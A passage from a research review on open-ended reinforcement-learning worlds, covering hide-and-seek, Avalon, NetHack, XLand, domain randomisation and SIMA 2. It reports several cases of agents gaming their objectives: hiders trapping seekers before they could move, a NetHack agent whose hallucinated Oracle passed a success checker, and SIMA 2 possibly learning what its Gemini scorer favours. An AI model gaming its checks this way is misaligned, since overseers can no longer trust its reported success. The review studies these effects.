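Walls mattered most. With random walls, one hider and one seeker reached all six stages even when the boxes never varied. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages, while one hider and one seeker reached only two. In some of these simpler worlds, the hider used a box as a movable shield instead of building a shelter.

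Removing the walls took away both the changing layouts and a useful building material, so the comparison does not separate the effects of variety and richness. In another simple world, the inner walls were fixed and only the doors moved between episodes. Agents there still reached four stages, so fixed walls were enough for much of the sequence.

A variant with food shows how sharply difficulty can affect what agents learn. Hiders earned extra reward for eating while hidden. Whenever they ate a piece of food, another appeared somewhere in a central square, so they needed a shelter around the whole square to keep eating safely. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as those of the play area, hiders learned to build this shelter after about 15 billion steps of experience. At a fifth, they needed about 45 billion. At a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.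 The seekers' rules were the same in all three cases, and only the amount of building required differed.

Competition over food can also teach agents a different skill from the one the designer wanted. In another variant, the seekers' only goal was to eat 50 pieces of food, and the researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers were allowed to move, and boxed them in.

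### Five tests of what the agents had learned

To measure transfer, Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks. They compared these agents with some that started from scratch and others that had first learned to seek out rarely visited situations, a simple form of curiosity.

| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes move out of sight and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
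| Lock and Return | Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the order in which four boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Construction From Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

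These are modest gains for agents that had practised for hundreds of millions of episodes. The tests used the same kinds of objects, senses and actions as the game and allowed further training. Even so, agents that had spent most of their training building shelters had no advantage in building one around a cylinder. The researchers suspect that the agents reused their ways of interpreting what they saw, but that their skills were too closely tied to the original game to carry over.

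The later stages of the arms race improved only some abilities. On Lock and Return, agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first. On Object Counting, agents from the first stage did best, and later ones lost the ability. On the construction tests, agents that had not yet learned to use any tools did about as well as those that had. An autocurriculum can therefore keep producing new strategies after it has stopped improving some of the abilities a designer cares about.

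### Populations that follow success

In Neural MMO, the designer sets the maximum population. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, made population size depend on how well agents were doing. They named the method after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes led to rising populations.

Training takes place on many copies of one world, called islands. All the agents in a species share a network, and the species sends more of them to islands where they have been earning more. Let μᵢ be the share of the species that goes to island i. Each island has a weight wᵢ, and

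μᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ).

Let φᵢ be the average reward on island i, and φ̄ the species' average across all islands. Apart from a term that keeps some agents on every island, the weight changes after each episode by

α × μᵢ × (φᵢ − φ̄),

where α sets the speed. An island with above-average rewards therefore fills up. The total number of agents is fixed, so growth on one island means migration from others. As an island becomes crowded, behaviour that used to pay well may stop paying, and the agents have to find something better.

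Leibo and colleagues tested this in a game called Clamity, on a map of 36 by 60 cells. Each agent starts as a swimming larva and can settle at any time. It then becomes a clam, which cannot move but filters food from the water until the episode ends at step 250. Rich feeding patches lie more than ten steps away, out of sight.

An agent that trains alone learns to settle immediately. Swimming ten steps takes up only about 4% of its feeding time, but it gains nothing unless it reaches a patch. With an added curiosity reward, agents reached the patches only occasionally. When many agents start together, they swim outward to find space, because clams whose shells touch get no food, and some reach the patches. After this training, agents also swam to a patch when they were alone, although the map was the same and they had practised alone for a small part of their training.

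Most of the best islands stabilized at a population of about 32. When the researchers fixed the population at 32 from the start, agents also found the patches, but less consistently, and they later went back to settling immediately. Crowding alone could lead agents to find the patches, and a changing population seemed to make this more reliable. The pressure in Clamity comes from scarcity of space, which reduces agents' reward without killing them or ending the episode.

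Another of their games helps separate the effects of population size and the number of policies, which are confounded in Neural MMO. Agents eat two kinds of shrub and earn more by eating the same kind repeatedly. Each kind slows the other's growth, so an agent that eats only one kind helps agents that eat the other. Runs with one species and with four, each with its own policy, reached the same population size, but agents in the four-species runs earned more. The number of policies can therefore affect what agents learn even when the population size is the same, and may explain part of the advantage of Neural MMO's larger populations.

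### Predators, falls and hunger in Avalon

*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) introduces a three-dimensional survival world with 17 kinds of animal. An episode ends when the agent's energy reaches zero. Predators and long falls reduce energy, and only eating restores it. The reward at each step is the change in energy.

Avalon has 20 tasks, of which 16 are basic and 4 combine several skills. All have the same reward and rules, but the world differs from task to task. The jumping task, for example, puts a chasm between the agent and its food, and the avoiding task puts a predator in the way. Scores are scaled so that an agent that acts at random gets 0 and the average human gets 1. The human scores come from 32 people who played the 1,000 test worlds in virtual reality.

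The best of three algorithms scored 0.27 on basic tasks and 0.04 on combined ones after 500 million steps, only slightly more than its 0.25 and 0.03 after 50 million. The algorithms date from 2022, so their scores are not evidence of what current agents could do.

All these agents trained with a curriculum that made a task slightly harder after each success and slightly easier after each failure. The researchers tested one algorithm without the curriculum, and it scored zero overall. It failed even at the simplest task, in which the agent only has to grab nearby food and bring it to its head, so danger cannot explain the failure. The agents had an unlimited supply of new worlds, but an untrained agent could earn reward in so few of them that training could not get started.

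The predator task gives more direct evidence about danger. Agents trained only on avoiding a predator did not learn to do it, while agents trained on all the basic tasks scored about 0.6 on it. The same pattern appeared with climbing and descending. A likely reason is that an agent gains little from getting past a predator until it can find and eat food, which it can learn in safer worlds.

Agents scored higher on avoiding the predator than on any other task except simple eating. They scored about 0.1 on stacking objects or building a bridge to reach food, and zero on throwing. A dangerous task is therefore not necessarily a difficult one, although these scores are relative to human players, who may also have found the predator hard to avoid.

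Training on the combined tasks, which mix several obstacles and dangers in one world, gave no clear benefit. Agents trained only on the 16 basic tasks, which each involve one problem, did at least as well on the combined tasks as agents trained on all 20.

### Deaths that hide the rest of the world

When a simulated world is deadly, an agent can die too early to see much of it. Suppose a dungeon has nine floors and an agent has a 50% chance of surviving each one. It reaches the ninth floor in one episode out of 256. If its chance is 10%, it reaches the ninth floor in one episode out of 100 million. At 1,000 steps per episode, a billion training steps make only a million episodes, so this agent would probably never see the last floor, and enlarging or enriching that floor would have no effect on what it learns.

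Craftax, a faster and larger successor to Crafter, has nine floors of increasingly difficult enemies. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best agent as of November 2025 averaged 18% of the maximum reward. *CODE-SHARP* (February 2026) limited its tests to the first four floors because its researchers knew of no trained algorithm that had got further. After a billion steps, the agent in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) collected wood almost every time and stone 96% of the time, but it collected a sapphire or a ruby, which lie deeper in the game, only about 1% of the time.

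Such low rates may result from the difficulty of making tools as well as from early death. An agent needs better tools as it goes deeper, and learning to make them takes a long chain of correct actions.

The one-floor version, Craftax-Classic, suggests that this second problem matters. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent that obtained almost every achievement after 10 billion steps of training but found a diamond in only 35% of episodes. Its episodes lasted 944 steps on average, and only five in 10,000 reached the limit of 10,000 steps, so it died about once every thousand steps. At that death rate, a discount factor of 0.99 would limit planning far more than the risk of death does. The diamond comes at the end of the longest chain of achievements, so difficulty is at least as likely as danger to explain why the agent often failed to find one.

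NetHack, a game from 1987, has the same problem on a larger scale. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes its randomly generated dungeon, which has more than 50 levels and often takes human players years to beat. Monsters and traps can kill an agent, and *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) points out that an agent that never eats soon starves, which limits how far it can get.

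The game's own score also discourages an agent from going deeper. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) notes that an agent can increase its score indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. Going deeper could stop it from earning those points. The researchers instead rewarded their agent for revealing new parts of the map, which eventually requires it to descend.

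*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle, deeper in the dungeon. The agent instead stayed on the first level and hunted for a yellow mould. It then hallucinated that a nearby creature was the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted this. A learning algorithm is more likely to exploit a safe loophole when the intended route is dangerous.

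BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, measures progress in NetHack by the deepest level and highest experience level that a player reaches. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains that the scale reflects how often humans who get that far go on to win. In BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, OpenAI's o1-preview had the best average progress, at 1.57%, and the best single run reached only the third level. That model dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to how well current language models play.

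### Changing the danger directly

A direct test would vary only the hazard rate or only the food supply, train agents at each setting and compare them on held-out worlds. Such experiments are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. The closest ones vary the type of danger, the reward for fighting or the test conditions.

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) compares predators with harmful pits. In both worlds, agents inherit weights that determine how strongly events such as eating or meeting a danger count as reward or punishment. Most prey evolved a distinct fear of predators, meaning a negative weight. The pits had a less consistent effect. Falling into one drained 10 units of energy, a loss that an agent good at finding food could withstand.

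This fits the evidence from Avida that adapting threats have a greater effect than fixed ones, but the predators and pits also differed in other ways. The number of pits stayed constant, while the number of predators rose and fell. The comparison therefore does not show whether agents need a danger that adapts, is more severe or varies over time.

Learning predators may be difficult to keep at a chosen level of danger. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that populations tend to become more stable when simulated predators learn, but often swing up and down and sometimes collapse when prey learn. Even if an experimenter sets the initial number of predators, the hazard rate may soon change greatly.

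*Dissecting Larval Zebrafish Hunting using Deep Reinforcement Learning Trained RNN Agents* (2025) varied how plentiful and how fast prey were in a simulated fish's world. The fish caught more prey when prey were plentiful and fewer when they were fast. The researchers made these changes while evaluating a trained agent, so the results show how it coped with scarcity but not whether training under scarcity would have made it more adaptable.

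*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) compared three levels of competition. Two agents had to stay inside a shrinking safe zone and could collect healing items or attack each other. In the least competitive version, each agent earned one point per step alive, and the episode continued until both were dead. In the middle version, the episode ended as soon as one died. In the most competitive version, agents also gained 100 points for a kill and lost 100 for dying.

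Agents learned to follow the safe zone and collect healing items in the first two versions, but did so much less consistently in the most competitive one. The rewards had unintended effects, so this result may not be evidence against extreme competition. In the middle version, killing the opponent ended the episode and stopped the killer from earning more reward, so agents learned to leave each other alone. In the most competitive version, an agent in an even fight was as likely to lose 100 points as to gain them, and the fight also ended the episode.

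Fanti's agents trained for only 10 million steps, whereas hide-and-seek agents needed more than 30 billion to learn to lock the ramps away. The result is therefore weak evidence about competition in general, but it shows that a designer can increase the stakes of fighting without making agents fight more or better.

Agents may not learn caution even when a predator hunts them throughout training. Han and colleagues compared such agents with mice and found that the agents showed little of the mice's wariness when the predator was out of sight.

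### Whether moderate danger works best

Theory suggests that some danger is better than none and that too much is harmful, because a hazard can make learning worthwhile but also leaves agents less time to benefit from what they learn. No experiment here tests this properly, which would require at least three hazard rates with the same task and reward, and a held-out test. Fanti used three levels of competition but did not find that the middle level was best, since agents learned the basics about equally well at the low and middle levels.

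The evidence that moderate difficulty helps agents learn is much better, and none of it required changing how deadly the world was. Avalon's agents learned nothing until a curriculum kept tasks near the edge of their ability, and XLand's learned more with a curriculum than without one. In hide-and-seek, agents learned more slowly as the area that hiders had to enclose grew, and eventually they didn't learn at all.

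The later parts of most survival worlds are both more dangerous and more difficult, so these worlds cannot separate the two effects. A grid world could. One group of agents would train on maps where a wolf's bite ends the episode. Another would face the same wolves but, after a bite, would continue from the same place with a penalty equal to the reward they would have lost by dying. Both groups would train for the same total number of steps. If the second group did better on new maps, death would be harmful mainly because it keeps agents from seeing the rest of the world. Repeating the experiment with faster wolves would show how much the result depends on how hard the wolves are to escape.

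Until someone runs such an experiment, the safest design is to start agents in a world where they can learn to find food, then add predators as the agents improve. Avalon's results support this order, which also lets agents see more of the world before it becomes deadly. No one yet knows how dangerous the world should eventually become.

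## Tests in worlds unlike the training world

An agent that has learned to find berries and avoid wolves in a grid world may do well on new maps of that world but fail if the ground becomes slippery, the wolves look different or it receives a new goal. A test can change the layout, physics, appearance, controls or goal, and success after one of these changes is weak evidence that the agent will handle the others.

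### DeepMind's first XLand agents

Two years before the Adaptive Agent, DeepMind trained agents in the first version of XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. The agent shared each world with up to two other players, and each player had its own goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one.

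Each episode lasted 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earned one point for every step in which its goal was satisfied. It could not see its points, so it had to judge from what it saw whether it had met the goal.

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last of five generations played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, covering 3.4 million different tasks over 200 billion steps. A curriculum filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent at the time.

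The researchers then tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks with games and worlds kept out of training. It scored at least one point in 95% of them, and the rest were impossible even for a human, such as tasks that required making an unwilling opponent hold an object. One point out of a possible 900 is a low bar, so the researchers also compared the agent's scores with the best that a mix of their other agents could achieve. The final agent reached at least 82% of that standard on nine tasks in ten, and 112% on the median task.

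The agent also attempted 42 tasks written by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek, capture the flag and king of the hill. It had never trained on any of these, but averaged 585 points out of 900. In capture the flag, it usually found the opponent's cube and carried it home, whereas the best agent of the previous generation often got lost on the way back. When hiding, it moved away from the seeker and often put a ramp between them.

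Hide-and-seek was only partly new to the agent. In training, its goal had often been to see another player, but that player had been trying to do something other than hide. The test required the agent to handle a new combination of familiar goals, which is easier than learning what it means to hide.

### Trial and error, and a fatal assumption

Some hand-written tasks put the agent in situations that could not occur in training. In one, it had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor, but the world had no ramp. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor. It froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it.

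In another task, a black cube and a yellow cube both had to be near a purple cube but not near each other. The solution is to put the purple cube between the other two. The agent moved the cubes around for about 50 seconds, looking at the result several times, and stopped once the arrangement was right.

Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to experiment whenever it did not know what to do. DeepMind cautioned that many of these behaviours looked accidental, although they occurred consistently. Moving things around until the goal is satisfied is useful in many worlds, but it is safe only where the agent can undo its mistakes.

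The agent's worst failures came in tasks where a chasm separated it from the object it had to reach, and anything that fell in could not get out. The agent should have built a ramp across, but it fell in. No training world had contained a place the agent could not escape, so millions of tasks had taught it to experiment without giving it a reason to check for traps first. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it had learned to assume it could not get trapped.

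The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps or lure another player onto a particular floor. The other player would have followed it, but the agent never discovered this because it did not experiment with the player's behaviour.

Further training fixed the luring problem in about 30 minutes. The researchers trained the agent for 100 million more steps, 0.05% of the number it had already taken, on each of several hand-written tasks. They compared it with an agent trained from scratch for the same time.

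| Agent | Average share of the maximum possible score |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, no further training | 39% |
| XLand agent, 100 million further steps | 77% |

The agents trained from scratch scored zero on most of these tasks, so the gain from earlier experience was much larger than in the hide-and-seek transfer tests, where experienced agents were at best slightly ahead. This may be because the XLand agents had trained on hundreds of thousands of games rather than one, but the two projects also used different tests and training methods.

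### What never changed in XLand

Stooke and colleagues deliberately gave all XLand tasks, including the tests, the same controls and rules of movement, similar object physics, and terrain made from a limited set of building blocks. The hand-written test games also used the same relations as the training games, so the agent never had to understand a new kind of goal.

In their *Proposal*, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner doubt that the results can be extrapolated, mainly because XLand is far from any real-world setting, whereas a language model trains on text in the same languages that people later use with it. The *Proposal* compares extrapolating from XLand to training and testing GPT-3 only on a restricted form of English, then trying to predict how a model of unrestricted English would perform.

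The results are still meaningful despite this objection, because an agent that had only memorised its 4,000 worlds could not have played new games in new ones. But the tests cannot show whether the agent would cope if objects weighed twice as much or its movements took effect a moment late. Roboticists have to deal with such changes because no simulator matches reality exactly.

### A robot hand trained in many kinds of physics

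Suppose a simulated robot hand learns to turn a cube under one exact level of friction. If the real cube is slightly more slippery, the hand may drop it. Domain randomisation is meant to prevent this by changing the simulator's physics from episode to episode. The real cube may then fall within the range the hand has learned to handle.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. Standard software chose which faces of the cube to turn. The network had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube, which is the harder problem for a robot.

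In earlier work, people chose the range of each physical quantity. Akkaya and colleagues automated this with a curriculum that started from a single simulation, calibrated to the real hand. It repeatedly set one quantity, such as friction, to the edge of its current range, while the others varied at random. The range grew if the hand performed well enough there and shrank if it performed badly. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth, and the cube's mass varied from 36 to 158 grams.

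The researchers measured how broad the training had become with the formula

breadth = (1/d) × Σᵢ ln(highᵢ − lowᵢ),

where d is the number of settings they varied, and highᵢ and lowᵢ are the ends of the range for setting i. Doubling every range raises the breadth by ln 2, or about 0.69. A negative value means only that the typical range is less than one unit wide.

They tested the effect of breadth on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a solid block to one random orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long or succeeded 50 times in a row. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

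| Training ranges | Breadth | Average successes, simulation | Average successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, after 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, after 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer and larger run | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, longest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

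The automatic policies improved on the real hand as their ranges widened, but they also trained for longer, so these rows alone don't show how much each change helped. A fairer comparison is between the policy trained with ranges chosen by people and the automatic policy after 13.8 days. They trained for the same time and did almost equally well in simulation, but the automatic policy succeeded about five times as often on the real hand. Its typical range was at least 1.6 times as wide.

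Ranges chosen by people can work if someone keeps adjusting them. An earlier policy trained on such ranges averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but only 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues reran it after changes to the hand and the simulator. Its training had covered the old hardware better than the new.

The Rubik's Cube was much harder. Scrambling it completely took 43 successful actions (26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube). Scrambling is as difficult for the hand as solving, and easier to repeat exactly. The best policy averaged 26.8 successful actions. It completed at least half the sequence in 6 of 10 trials and all of it in 2. In these trials, sensors in the cube measured how far each face had turned. When cameras had to supply this information as well, the average fell to 12.8 and the policy never completed the sequence.

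### Learning the feel of a new cube

The memory in the hand's network turned out to be important. Akkaya and colleagues expected that a network with limited capacity could not store a separate solution for every kind of physics. It would have to identify the physics and adjust, as in the earlier experiments where networks stopped memorising tasks and began to learn them.

The researchers tested the robot hand in 10,000 simulated trials. Its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a trial or suddenly changed the physics, it slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a joint, it became much more likely to fail and then gradually improved, although it never did as well as an undamaged hand.

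The researchers could also predict some features of the simulation from the network's memory. Their guesses about whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were little better than chance at the start of a trial, but over 80% accurate within seconds. Nobody had trained the network to record the cube's size, so it had apparently learned to do so because the information was useful.

This adaptation helped only if the hand kept hold of the cube long enough. The policy was most likely to fail during its first few flips, before it had learned much about the cube. In a world where failure is fatal, the same agent would be in the most danger at the start, before it had adapted.

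The researchers put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which had been part of training. The hand could still turn and flip the cube several times under each condition, but the researchers did not measure how much worse it performed.

Physics and appearance changed between training and test, while the body, controls and goal stayed the same. Transfer widened with the range of tasks in the pool, not with their number.

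But in simulation, policies that faced a wide fixed range from the start learned more slowly, and the widest ranges slowed them most. Widening the range gradually worked much better. The researchers suspected that if a task were hard enough, a policy trained on the full range from the beginning would never start learning.

Robotics researchers have since found a way to get much of the variety from human records rather than from a simulator. They take a network already trained on internet text and images, then train it further to control a robot. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how such networks can generalise to new objects and scenes, and names Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models of 2025 as examples.

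### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

The SIMA Team, also at Google DeepMind, applied the same idea to video games. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, the company's language model, that sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing in ten training environments, seven of them commercial games. The team then improved it with reinforcement learning in the same environments.

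The team tested SIMA 2 mainly in two unfamiliar games and compared it with its predecessor, SIMA 1, which was not built on Gemini. In Minecraft, the team chose 50 types of task, such as mining coal or killing a zombie. SIMA 2 completed 26 of them, and SIMA 1 completed 2. The other game, ASKA, is a Viking survival game about gathering resources, building a village and fighting. There, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object beside it, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus.

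The team also tested people who had played other video games but not Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. These success rates can't be compared with SIMA 2's 26 types out of 50, because an agent can complete a type of task once and fail it many other times. The team also warned that people more often failed because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they explored badly.

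Without game training, the smaller Gemini model used for SIMA 2 succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger one at 7.0%, even after considerable work on their instructions. Knowing what a campfire is, for example, did not enable them to walk to one. These were 2025 models, so the results don't reliably indicate how newer ones would perform without such training.

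Game training without a language model seems not to have been enough either, since SIMA 1 trained on nearly all the same games as SIMA 2 but could barely play new ones. The comparison doesn't isolate what Gemini added, because SIMA 2 also had newer training data and reinforcement learning. Still, much of SIMA 2's success in new games probably came from combining the ability to act, which it learned from the games, with Gemini's knowledge of objects, words and common game rules.

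"Unfamiliar" is hard to define for SIMA 2 because the agent is built on Gemini. SIMA 2 had never trained on playing Minecraft, but the internet is full of explanations of the game, and Gemini had learned its terms and appearance well. ASKA is a better test because it only became available in June 2024, though the agent could still read labels on the screen. In The Gunk, an adventure game it had not played before, it worked out how to use a new suction device from the words "absorb" and "hold".

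Fighting was one of SIMA 2's weaker skills even in its training games. The team attributed this partly to the fast, precise movements required. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for instance, a player has to approach from downwind, crouch and attack quickly. An agent can use general knowledge to recognize a deer or a threat, but that knowledge does not give it the reflexes to respond.

### Practice in generated worlds

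Genie 3 is a neural network that generates realistic scenes in response to a player's actions. A designer can describe a town or forest in words, and an agent can then move around in it. SIMA 2, an agent trained only in games and research simulators, could find its way to places and objects in many of these scenes.

The SIMA Team also let SIMA 2 practise there. One copy of Gemini proposed tasks and another scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all tasks in city scenes, where it had practised, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised. For example, practice at finding things such as a lollipop in a sweet shop seemed to help it find a red mushroom outdoors.

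The test changed the scenery a great deal but kept the same controls, generator and general kind of task. Most tasks involved navigating to something, so the results are weak evidence about how dangerous a training world must be. Gemini also scored both the practice and the test, so some of the gain could have come from learning what Gemini would score highly.

In ASKA too, SIMA 2 improved with repeated rounds of practice, going from passing fewer than a quarter of the tasks in one set to passing them all, by Gemini's scoring. To improve this way, it had to be able to fail and try again.

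### Whether caution transfers

An agent can have a high success rate on new worlds and still seriously lack caution. The better of the two networks in CoinRun eventually completed 98% of new levels. If every failure were fatal, an agent with that success rate would have only a 13% chance of surviving 100 new levels in a row. The severity of an agent's failures therefore matters as much as their number.

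Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, counted failures from touching lava separately from failures from running out of time. Their agents moved around a 5 by 5 grid with one goal and one cell of lava. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, touching the lava lost 1 point, and either one ended the episode. Running out of time carried no penalty. In the harder version, the agent saw only the 3 by 3 cells around it and had to uncover the rest of the map.

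The agents trained on a limited set of maps until they stopped improving, then had one attempt at each new map. The rules and the look of the lava stayed the same, so the agents only had to avoid a familiar danger in a new place. Agents that did perfectly in training still walked into lava on new maps, even after training on 1,000 maps. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier study of similar worlds in which 10,000 training maps were enough for perfect results, though that study was not specifically about safety.

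Two remedies reduced these deaths, even with very few training maps. One was to train nine networks separately and average their estimates of how good each action was. Networks that start from different random weights tend to make different mistakes. In one example, the agent would have stepped into the lava if it had followed a single network, but it avoided the lava when it followed the average of all nine.

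The other remedy was a blocker, a separate network that learned from deaths in training to recognise fatal actions. If the blocker rated the agent's chosen action as too dangerous, the agent tried its next choice. With more than 100 training maps, agents with a blocker solved fewer new maps than ordinary agents, possibly because the blocker also rejected safe actions. The extra caution may be worthwhile where death is permanent, but an agent will starve if its blocker rejects the actions it needs to get food.

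Averaging several agents or taking a majority vote among them didn't help much in CoinRun. Kenton and colleagues used a simplified version with lava as the only hazard and trained five agents on each set of 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Combining the agents helped slightly with 10 levels but brought no significant improvement overall. This is probably because an agent in the grid dies one step after a bad decision, while in CoinRun it may jump several steps before it lands in the lava, and it can't turn back in mid-air. A blocker that recognises only the last step before death would therefore act too late.

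The five agents were still useful as a warning system. Let μ be their average estimate of future reward and σ the spread of their estimates. Kenton and colleagues combined these into a score,

U = αμ + βσ,

where α and β set how much each part counts. When the agents had trained on only 10 levels, including their disagreement made it easier to predict a death one step ahead. It helped less with predictions further ahead, and less when the agents had trained on more levels. An agent could use such a warning to call for human help, although one step is very little notice.

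*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that first practises in varied simulators where failure is harmless. It learns to predict what its actions will do, which states are catastrophic and how uncertain its predictions are. While adapting to a new and dangerous setting, it uses these predictions to plan, avoiding actions that might lead to a catastrophe. In tests that included driving and handling objects, it earned more reward with fewer failures than agents using other adaptation methods.

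Knowledge of danger can transfer, but designers may have to build in a cautious way of using it. Zhang and colleagues' agent had experienced catastrophes during practice and had a rule for avoiding actions it was unsure about. The XLand agent had neither, and it fell into the chasm. A designer who wants caution should therefore include some mistakes that cannot be undone within an episode, and vary them enough that the agent cannot memorise what they look like.

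### Which kinds of scale widened transfer

The studies are easier to compare by what changed between training and test.

| Test | What stayed the same | What changed | What the training varied or combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agents on new games | Physics, controls, appearance, kinds of goal | Layouts, combinations of goals, other players | Millions of tasks chosen by a curriculum |
| Robot hand | Body, controls, goal | Physics, appearance | Wider ranges of physics and longer training |
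| SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft | Keyboard and mouse, instructions in words | Rules, appearance, menus | Ten environments plus a language model |
| SIMA 2 in natural Genie 3 scenes | Generator, controls, mostly finding things | Scenery | Practice in city scenes |
| Lava grids | Rules, appearance, goal, danger | Layout | Number of maps |

The robot hand gives the clearest evidence that more variety in training improves performance in a world with different physics. The XLand agents did far better on new tasks than agents trained from scratch, but Stooke and colleagues did not compare small and large task pools. The Adaptive Agents Team later made that comparison and found that the larger pool helped, but they also tested agents only in XLand. For SIMA 2, nobody has separated the effect of the number of games from the effect of the language model.

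None of these experiments varied world size or population size on its own. The closest evidence about danger is still the foraging skill of Avida prey trained with predators, but Wagner and colleagues tested that skill only in familiar surroundings.

Meulemans and colleagues proposed varying the area of the world, the number of objects, the kinds of goal and the number of players separately, then measuring how much computation an agent needs to generalise well. They began with a simple count. If an agent can choose among A actions in each of S states under each of G goals, the number of possible fixed policies is

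A^(S × G).

Doubling the number of states or the number of goals squares this total. The real difficulty should grow much more slowly, because an agent can treat similar states alike and doesn't have to consider every policy.

They suggested starting with simple two-dimensional worlds, where many such runs would be feasible, and keeping some colours and objects out of training. The robot hand is a reason to keep out some physics as well. In a world with wolves, the equivalent would be to train some agents on small maps and others on large ones, with the same variety of terrain and danger, then put them all on a map where the ice is thin.

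## Language-model agents and the scaling of training environments

The most general AI agents of 2026 are language models that use software tools. They can search the web, edit files, run programs and query databases to reach a goal that a user describes in ordinary words. They learned first by predicting large amounts of human text, and then by practising in many software environments where a program checks their work. The training that developers describe does not include predators or a need to find food.

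Language-model agents are the strongest challenge to the idea that general ability requires a large and dangerous world. Avida's prey and the hide-and-seek agents learned something useful from their enemies, but none of them could plan a holiday or repair a program. If an agent can learn to do both without facing danger, designers do not have to simulate danger to get a general agent.

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that four leading commercial models completed 80% to 85% of the tasks in τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of airlines, shops and telephone companies. The same models completed 33% to 55% of the tasks in MCP-Mark, which involve longer work with files, databases and websites. Newer models have since replaced these four, so the scores understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

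The usual reply is that people wrote the text that language models train on, and those people learned what they know in a large and dangerous world. A field guide can list a mushroom as deadly because somebody once ate it, and both its readers and a model trained on it learn this at no risk. The same reply applies to GPT-3, the model that led Ngo to concede that training worlds might matter less.

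The reply may be right about where general ability first came from, but that does not justify the advice to build a dangerous simulation. If people have already written down the lessons of danger, a designer can copy them from text. The case for simulated danger is then strongest for agents that start without text and for lessons that people never wrote down.

The reply would be hard to test directly, because nobody has a large body of text by authors who never faced danger. But there is evidence that what a model learns from practice in an environment depends heavily on what it already knows. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to train a small language model in SciWorld, a text simulation of a science laboratory. The model almost never succeeded, even after extensive reinforcement learning, so they had to train it on expert demonstrations first. SIMA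 2's success in unfamiliar games probably also owed much to the language model inside it.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, found a similar limit. Training in hundreds of software environments raised a model's score by 26.7 percentage points on test tasks that needed few tool calls, but by only 1.1 points on those that needed the most. They concluded that success on hard tasks depends on abilities the model already has.

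### How to build a software environment

A software environment has four parts: a starting state, a set of tools, a task, and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. In a programming environment, the starting state might be a program with a known bug. The tools are a text editor and a command line, the task is a user's bug report, and the checker runs a set of tests.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how an AI agent can build such environments automatically. Given a subject such as travel planning, the agent collects data on cities, hotels and restaurants from the internet and stores it in a database. It then writes tools, such as a function that lists every hotel in a city.

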